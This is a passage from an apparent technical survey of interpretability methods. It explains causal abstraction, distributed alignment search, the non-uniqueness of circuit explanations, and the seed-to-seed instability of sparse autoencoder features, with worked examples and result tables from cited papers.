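h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Later neurons compute y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and the network answers "true" when y = 0. To translate its states into states of H, set B₁ = 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ = 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C = 1 if y = 0. Call this translation τ, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if

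τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i, where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. We can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same place.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, and the network's answer is "true". Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 gives y = |0 − 1| = 1, which changes the answer to "false". In the causal model, the same intervention is do(B₁ = 1). The second pair still doesn't match, so B₂ = 0 and C = 0, which is also "false".

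Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern objected that the definition is too permissive, partly because one can choose ω separately from τ and so hide real differences between the models. They also show that whether a high-level model works can depend on which interventions are allowed. In their example, two advertisements influence 99 voters, and the high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups. This works if the only interventions are on the advertisements. But if an intervention fixes one person's vote, the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters, so it is unclear which high-level intervention could correspond to it.

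Beckers and Halpern's remedy is constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into separate cells, one cell Π_X for each high-level variable X, with an optional cell for leftovers. A map π_X turns the values of the variables in Π_X into a value of X. These maps determine both the translation τ, which applies them to all the cells, and the translation ω, which turns do(Π_X = v) into do(X = π_X(v)). H is a constructive abstraction of L if the pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction the central notion of causal abstraction and the strongest that Beckers and Halpern define.

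In the small network, the cell for B₁ is {h₁, h₂}, and neither neuron is enough alone. The first pair is unequal in both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. Copying only h₁ from the second input into the first gives (0, 0), which wrongly represents the pair as equal. Copying both neurons gives (0, 1), which correctly represents it as unequal.

### Distributed alignment search

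Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. Suppose the magazine reprints a piece only if it is enthusiastic (p = 1) and about science (q = 1). A network could compute

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

which rotates p and q by 20 degrees, and reprint when h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. This gives the right decision in all four cases. Now take a hostile science piece, with h = (−0.34, 0.94), and replace h₁ with its value for an enthusiastic science piece, 0.60. If h₁ carried sentiment, the network should now reprint the piece, but the sum is only 1.54. Rotating the activation back before the swap recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Changing p to 1 then gives a sum of 1.88, and the network reprints the piece as predicted.

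Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, from which this example is adapted, developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such rotations by gradient descent. On the equality task, it works as follows:

1. **Hypothesise the variables.** The researcher proposes a high-level model, such as H with B₁ and B₂, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable.
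2. **Work out what a swap should do.** Take (A, A, B, C) as the base input and (D, E, F, F) as the source. The answer to both is "false". If B₁ in the base takes its value from the source, neither pair matches any more, so H predicts "true".
3. **Learn a rotation R.** The network processes both inputs, and the base activation is replaced by a* = R⁻¹(P₀Ra_base + P₁Ra_source). Here P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to B₁ and P₀ keeps the rest. Training adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap agrees with H. The network's own weights stay fixed.
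4. **Score the result.** Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that H predicts.

The inputs in step 2 make this a demanding test because copying the answer from either one would give "false". To produce the correct result, the network must combine a relation from one input with a relation from the other.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples. Each object was represented by a random vector, and the networks also solved the task perfectly for vectors they had not seen. For networks with 32 neurons per layer and 16 dimensions per variable, DAS reached the following IIA, where guessing gives about 0.50.

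| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the two-relation model reached 1.00 in the first layer. Searching over groups of neurons without any rotation gave a best score of 0.60 in that layer. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used to train R. Overfitting is still unlikely, because a rotation in 32 dimensions has only 496 free parameters and the researchers trained it on 640,000 examples.

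They also applied DAS to untrained networks that solved the task no better than chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small layers, but it could in layers far wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a large enough random network contains structure that a search can exploit. A high IIA in a very wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the IIA of an untrained network.

Even a perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has computed the variable at that point, because a swap can transfer a relation by transferring the things it relates. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" and looked for the identity of the first object. They reached only 0.51, which suggests that the network stores the relation itself.

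The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within that subspace recovered the identity of a word with an IIA of up to 0.98. The apparent entailment variable therefore came close to just storing the identities of the two words, and a later layer could still have compared them.

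### What makes the variable unique

DAS can determine a subspace, but not the coordinates inside it. If we rotate the 16 coordinates of B₁ within their subspace, P₁ still selects the same subspace and every swap has the same effect. Swaps also don't fully determine what the values mean. Replacing "matches" with "differs" in both B₁ and B₂ leaves the rule C = [B₁ = B₂] unchanged, so both versions predict the same result for every swap.

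Even the subspace isn't necessarily unique. If a direction has no effect on the output, adding it to the subspace for B₁ doesn't change any score. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) therefore describes the alignment with a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The number of dimensions also has to be chosen. Standard DAS requires a manual search, while the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number.

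The variable also depends on the high-level model. In the table above, the model with both relations and the model with only the first fit equally well in layer 1. These two are compatible because the second just leaves out B₂. But the definition also allows two conflicting models to fit, and the paper that introduced exact transformations gives no criterion for choosing between them.

Another circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that the allowed maps and interventions matter just as much. The circuit computes D₁ = [x₁ = x₂] and, separately, the final answer D₂ directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂. Setting D₁ therefore has no effect on the output, and the natural conclusion is that the circuit doesn't use D₁.

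We can now define B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂]. This change of variables is invertible, and when the circuit runs normally, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In the new variables, the circuit is identical to H, and B₁ affects the output. This is possible because do(B₁ = 0) now corresponds to two changes in the original circuit, setting D₁ to 0 and replacing the mechanism of D₂ with one that reports whether the second pair differs.

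We can reject this reading of the circuit if we permit only rotations and swaps of coordinates, but we have to accept it if we permit any invertible map and the interventions that come with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even a definition of implementation this broad, but they add that a true claim of implementation need not explain much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment maps are unrestricted. A claim that a network has a causal variable is therefore incomplete without the high-level model, the class of alignment maps and the set of interventions.

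### How many explanations fit one small network

Fixing all three choices may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These use different intermediate variables, so they are different explanations of the same behaviour.

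They searched in two ways. First, they listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and kept those that still computed XOR with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose IIA was 1 for every intermediate variable.

The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The second found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. Neither search counted relabelling 0 as 1 as a new explanation.

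The circuit readings disagree less than their number suggests, because some differ only in cases that no input can produce. In a circuit from another network studied by Méloux and colleagues, a neuron receives two signals, "A and B are not both 1" and "neither A nor B is 1". They count a reading in which this neuron computes "at least one signal is on" separately from one in which it copies the first signal. The two readings disagree only when the second signal is on and the first is off, which is impossible for any input. Intervening on the second signal alone could create this case, and the neuron's response would then fit at most one reading.

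The alignments are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness because they have passed a test by intervention. This test excludes many candidates but can leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth on the other network, and only four could be aligned with it.

The problem grew with network size. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four brought no significant further reduction. This fits the idea that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative explanations.

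The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, most of them with only three neurons, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are too large for any such count, and they do far more than compute XOR, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations would fit a language model.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter criteria, since IIA tests only part of what causal abstraction requires. Full abstraction must account for all the network's states, including those of neurons the explanation leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each gives accurate predictions and control. Such explanations may be enough for someone who wants to steer the outputs studied, but they don't establish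 which variables the network computes.

### Which changes of coordinates preserve a causal variable

Even when we have a causal abstraction and know which block of coordinates carries each concept, another training run or method may return the same blocks with different coordinates inside them. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* which changes of coordinates leave the abstraction intact. Their answer connects causal abstraction to the blockwise guarantees of identifiability theory.

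Let T be any invertible change of coordinates. We can always rewrite the model in the new coordinates, where an intervention I becomes T∘I∘T⁻¹. This preserves the exact transformation by construction, but the transformation may no longer be constructive. A constructive transformation requires that each concept depends on its own block of coordinates and that setting the concept means setting that block to fixed values.

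Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the loss with XOR. Let s₁ = 1 if a text is enthusiastic and s₂ = 1 if it is about science, with each variable as its own block. The new coordinates are y₁ = s₁ ⊕ s₂ and y₂ = s₂, where ⊕ is XOR. Setting s₁ to 0 makes every text hostile.

| Text | (s₁, s₂) | (y₁, y₂) before | (y₁, y₂) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic, science | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Enthusiastic, sport | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
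| Hostile, science | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Hostile, sport | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

This intervention sets s₁ to a constant in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it copies y₂ into y₁, so the value written to y₁ depends on the topic. The two concepts no longer have separate blocks, because reading sentiment requires both coordinates (s₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂), while reading topic requires only y₂. The earlier circuit with D₁ and D₂ involved the same kind of change, with "equal" in place of "different".

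A rotation can cause the same problem. In the Gaussian example, with u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, setting sentiment to zero means setting u to −s₂/√2 and v to s₂/√2, which both depend on the topic of the text.

By the theorem, a change is safe for every abstraction built on the given blocks exactly when it has the form T = σ∘D, where D applies a separate invertible map to each block and σ then permutes the coordinates. The permutation may scatter a block's coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to that block.

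These changes are safe because a concept can still be read and set in the new coordinates. To read it, one collects the coordinates of its block, inverts the map inside the block and applies the old π. Fixing the values of the old block also fixes the values of the new one.

To prove the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction that discards nothing, in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If this abstraction still holds after T is applied, each old block must be computable from a single new block. T⁻¹ therefore acts block by block, up to a permutation of the blocks, and so does T.

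A change outside this class must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave others intact. Suppose there are four binary coordinates in two blocks, and the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ by x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ by x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks, but it preserves both concepts, because x₃ cancels out of the first and the second doesn't depend on x₁ or x₂.

In practice, this means treating the whole block as the unit when editing a concept, for example when an SAE splits one concept across several latents. The theorem takes the blocks, the high-level model and an exact abstraction as given. It doesn't help to find them, and it doesn't reduce the number of rival algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found.

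#### A transfer experiment

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. A known nonlinear formula computed each observation, a list of ten numbers, from two pairs of independent factors, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). The researchers trained autoencoders that encoded each observation as two blocks of two coordinates. The decoders added a separate contribution from each block, as the formula did for each pair. Only s₁ and s₂ were high-level concepts.

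Because each block also carried a second factor, many block values corresponded to the same value of s₁. To set s₁ to a target value, the researchers chose the corresponding block value closest to the current one. They made this edit in a reference model and translated it into other models with affine maps fitted between matching blocks. They then compared the decoded result with what the true formula gives when only s₁ changes.

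The error was about 0.007 of the data's variance in the reference model and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the four models that received the edits. Reconstruction alone had an error of 0.007 to 0.008, so translating the edits added little more.

This is a favourable setting because the decoder has the same additive form as the true formula, and the researchers used labelled examples to match the blocks to the concepts. The high-level model also has no rule connecting s₁ and s₂, so the experiment tests whether edits transfer but not whether a network carries out a computation. The researchers kept only four of ten models as receiving models, because only those reconstructed the data well enough. The other six had errors of about 0.10, and it is unknown whether their blocks matched those of the reference model.

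## Whether repeated training finds the same concepts

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If two runs on the same activations differ only in the seed but return different dictionaries, it is unclear whether either dictionary can be called the model's concepts. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs uncover two different mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That follows if each dictionary is supposed to be complete. But if the network has more concepts than the dictionary has atoms, each run could find a different selection of real ones. Two dictionaries could also describe the same structure in different ways, as two maps of the same place can use different grids.

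### Latents that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the atoms, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

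Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents with no counterpart in another run. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that reaches zero, which is evidence against there being a small set of concepts that a few runs would find in full.

Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically generated description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have no sign that the first latent existed.

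Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results from 96 runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their TopK SAEs had 16,384 latents and used 64 at a time to reconstruct activations from GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the second group, but it still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

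Both groups of researchers found that TopK SAEs become less stable as k grows, and that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's latents were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. Some of the ReLU SAE's stability therefore comes with worse reconstruction.

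These figures may also overstate the agreement between runs, because all the runs in each study saw the data in the same order. A shared seed can inflate agreement even more. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Earlier work matched latents across neighbouring layers in this collection, and its success may have depended on the shared seed.

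### Larger dictionaries split and recombine concepts

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the latents too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Latents whose cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved it. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure", which had a cosine of about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE. Latents above the threshold mostly duplicated existing ones and improved the reconstruction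 only when they were swapped in for those duplicates.

Some of these replacements resembled several smaller latents, which suggested they were combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE, treating the atoms as activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four per atom. It decomposed the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

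The parts also resembled latents from SAEs of a similar size trained directly on GPT-2, so the decomposition isn't just a product of the second round of training. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the Einstein atom may contain something specific to Einstein that the listed parts leave out. The experiment shows that many latents can be divided further, but not that the network builds them from these parts.

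### How the score affects the answer

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They also used the Hungarian algorithm, but reported the average absolute cosine between matched atoms, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. They argue that researchers should report such a score routinely, because otherwise they may have to start interpreting the dictionary again after every training run.

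The same pair of dictionaries could have an average cosine of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42%. If 42% of the matched pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the average would be 0.80, though only 42% would pass a threshold of 0.7. But the different scores don't explain all of the disagreement, because about 83% of the pairs in Song, Muhamed and colleagues' experiment had a cosine above 0.58. Their SAEs were half as wide and used a different kind of activation. They also selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than typical.

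Matched latents with a high cosine similarity tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

The usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient about rotation. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two orthogonal atoms can rotate by any amount within their plane and still pass. In the earlier Gaussian example, sentiment and topic have a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the rotated coordinates for praise of sport and praise of science, so the two pairs would pass as the same concepts.

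The choice between one-to-one matching and taking each latent's nearest neighbour matters less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods produced almost the same matches. Requirements on the encoder can matter far more, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the fraction above 0.7 and the stricter shared fraction separately.

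*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, comparing an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by atom gave the same partner for 67% of the latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. When the smaller training set was 50 million tokens, these figures rose to 83% and 29%.

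Agreement about partners is weak evidence of a shared concept. In one such pair, from a different SAE, one latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The runs also appear to have started from the same random weights, because the latent has the same position in both dictionaries in two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print. A common start could produce agreement about partners even where training has given the partners different meanings.

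SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens, however, already reconstructed activations almost as well as the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE can therefore become useful for reconstructing activations well before its individual latents become reproducible.

### Nelson and colleagues' experiments

All these scores compare dictionaries, but stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, so Nelson and colleagues also compared the codes. After matching the atoms, they divided the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. This ratio ignores the size of the coefficients, so they also measured the distance between the two codes relative to their average length.

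They first added negative coefficients to the standard TopK SAE (AbsTopK), then the penalty on near-dependence (iSAE), and finally the five-step encoder (iSAE-ME).

The first tests used artificial activations with 768 dimensions, built from 4,096 known atoms. In one dataset the atoms were independent random directions, and in the other they came in clusters, so some were similar to each other.

| SAE | Error, independent atoms | Atom cosine | Overlap | Error, clustered atoms | Atom cosine | Overlap |
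|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 |

With independent atoms, iSAE-ME gave almost identical results from run to run. AbsTopK's atoms had an average cosine of 0.935, but the overlap between its codes was only 0.487, so the codes need their own measure. When Nelson and colleagues kept AbsTopK's dictionaries but computed the codes with a classical algorithm that selects atoms one at a time, the overlap rose to 0.914. The dictionaries were therefore good enough, and the low overlap came from the encoder.

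The comparison with TopK is less fair. The artificial coefficients were negative half the time, so TopK would have needed twice as many atoms as it had.

Activations from Pythia-160M gave a different ranking. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Atom cosine | Overlap | Code distance | Model's loss | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
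|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of the 40 active latents for a typical activation. Two AbsTopK runs share about 31. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but also the lowest overlap and the least similar atoms. Its code distance was still smaller than TopK's, which could happen if its runs differ more often in which latents are active, but mostly in latents with small coefficients. Whether iSAE-ME is less stable than TopK therefore depends on whether one cares about which concepts are active or about the ones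 with the largest coefficients.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from training, which can end in different solutions, rather than from the form of the encoder. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, iSAE had the highest overlap, at 0.585, compared with 0.519 for TopK and 0.356 for iSAE-ME, but no version was the most stable on every kind of data.

The last four columns of the table for Pythia measure usefulness. The model's loss is its error in predicting text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recover a known concept. The last two scores measure whether deleting latents removes a misleading correlation, and whether it affects the intended concept without affecting others. AbsTopK was the most stable but had the highest loss, the lowest probing accuracy and the lowest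 score for targeted perturbation. TopK's codes were much less stable, but it scored highest on probing and on removing correlations. The probing scores are too close to rank the methods, but these results don't suggest that more stable codes make an SAE more useful for these tasks.

### Small changes to the text

Even in a single trained SAE, the set of active latents can be unstable when the text changes slightly. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents originally active on the noun were no longer active, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, the researchers had expected the original latents to stay active and new ones to join them.

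Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents in much the same way. In the middle layers of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. At the noun itself, most of these latents now had scores near zero rather than strongly negative, so nothing seemed to be suppressing them.

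The SAE may not be at fault, since the network may represent a shovel differently after "yellow", or may no longer need some of the information at that point. But if "shovel" loses a third of its latents when an adjective is added, the absence of a latent is poor evidence that the text lacks the corresponding property. This would be true even if every seed produced the same dictionary.

### What the unstable latents could be

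Some researchers reply that unstable latents are rare and unimportant. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their lower frequency, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and groups of related words.

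Rarity explains only part of the instability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in others. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, 64% of the latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, frequency scored 0.61, while the average cosine between a latent's atom and its ten nearest neighbours scored 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

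A latent may also matter even if its average effect is small. Explained variance and prediction loss are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that responds only to a rare trigger phrase would hardly change either measure.

A second reply is that the unstable latents together span a stable subspace. Different runs would then find the same subspace but different atoms within it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true atoms pointed in general directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group in nearly every run, but a latent for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is expected from the earlier three-atom example, where a plane with too many atoms allowed several codes for the same activation.

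In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run also accounted well for the unstable atoms in other runs. But the subspace these atoms occupied had an effective dimension about 60% of the activation's, or roughly 450 to 500, so it constrains them far less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

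If there is a stable subspace, some matches between runs might be accidental, because a crowded subspace is likely to contain an atom close to any given one. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the stable latents seem to be real counterparts. The test provides little evidence about the unmatched latents, which the subspace reply is meant to explain.

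The third reply is that different dictionaries can validly divide the same geometric structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent a curved set of activations either with a small group of atoms that span the space containing the whole curve, or with many atoms that each cover a short piece of it. For example, two runs could both reconstruct the seven days of the week, which lie on a circle, even if one learned a few atoms that span the circle's plane, none specific to a single day, and the other learned a separate atom for each day.

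The second and third replies preserve the claim that SAEs find something real in the network, but they identify the reproducible object as a subspace or a curve. A single latent is then one way of describing part of that object, so these replies don't justify naming, monitoring or deleting one latent.

### Perfectly stable and wrong

An SAE can recover the true features well even when agreement between runs is low. In one of Song, Muhamed and colleagues' artificial tests, the data had 80 true features and the SAE had 160 latents. Recovery of the true features scored 0.95, but agreement between runs scored only 0.77. The first score counts only the 80 best-matching latents, while the second includes the surplus ones, which can differ from run to run.

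The opposite case is more dangerous, and a precise version of an example from Leask and colleagues illustrates it. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three vectors for colour (red, green or blue) to one of three for shape (circle, square or triangle). All six vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose we train a TopK SAE on these activations with nine latents, k = 1 and no offset. Each reconstruction is then a multiple of a single atom, so the SAE can reconstruct all nine combinations exactly only if it has one atom for each, such as "blue square".

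Every run that reaches zero error therefore returns the same nine atoms and codes, apart from their order. The cosine between matched atoms is 1, the overlap is 1 and the code distance is 0. But no latent represents blue or square alone, so setting the "blue square" latent to zero erases the shape along with the colour.

Comparing the SAE with the true atoms might not reveal the mistake either, because the cosine between "blue square" and "blue" is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, just above the usual threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues report that in their artificial tests, agreement between runs served as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true atoms. In this example, agreement is 1 and recovery is 0.71, so the bound doesn't hold in general.

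The mistake shows up on a combination missing from the training data. If the training data had no blue triangles, eight latents would reconstruct it perfectly and just as stably. When a blue triangle appears, the SAE's best reconstruction uses one latent with either the right colour or the right shape, which accounts for only a quarter of the activation's squared length. An SAE with the six true atoms and k = 2 could represent it exactly. Retraining the eight-latent SAE with other seeds would not reveal the problem, because every run would fail on the blue triangle in the same way.

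## How much freedom the map from activations to concepts may have

An encoder that computes one weighted sum per latent will miss some concepts, and so will a search for single directions. A more flexible map from activations to concepts misses fewer, but it can itself compute a concept that the network never computed. A researcher who sees only the map's good results will then wrongly attribute that concept to the network.

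Interventions seemed to offer protection, because they test whether the network uses what the map finds. With an unrestricted alignment map, they offer none.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as strings of text and digital images can.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
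3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the later layers give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Every algorithm that solves the same task then has an alignment map under which all interchange interventions give the result the algorithm predicts, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is exactly 1.

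This includes absurd algorithms. Suppose a network decides which pieces a magazine should reprint. One algorithm for this task works out the right decision, checks twice whether the text has an even number of letters, and reverses the decision if the two checks disagree. The checks normally always agree, so the algorithm solves the task. If we replace the first check's result with its result for a text of the other parity, the checks disagree and the algorithm gives the opposite decision. Nobody thinks the network works this way, but under some alignment map, every such swap in the network's activations also reverses the network's decision.

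An example with four texts shows how the proof works. Texts 1 and 2 have an even number of letters, texts 3 and 4 have an odd number, and the network reprints only text 1. The map turns each text's activation into two coordinates that both equal the text's number, so text 3 becomes (3, 3). If we assign the first coordinate to B, it determines B's value because it identifies the text. This would be true whatever B meant.

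A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. With text 1 as the base and text 3 as the source, the result is (3, 1). No unmodified text has these coordinates, so the map's inverse can send them to any unused activation. The algorithm predicts "reject" here, so we choose an activation that makes the later layers output "reject". For (2, 1) the parities agree, so we choose one that makes the later layers output "reprint". We can choose the activation like this for twelve of the sixteen combinations. The other four are the unmodified texts, on which the network is right by assumption 5. The construction still works with infinitely many texts, because they use only countably many activations, while uncountably many activations produce each answer.

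Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption for transformers with random weights, and in a network trained on an equality task they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. The third can fail if the output layer is too narrow for the vocabulary, though language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision.

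The theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. In the example, the map is a lookup table, and its entries for the first four texts don't determine the entries for a fifth.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

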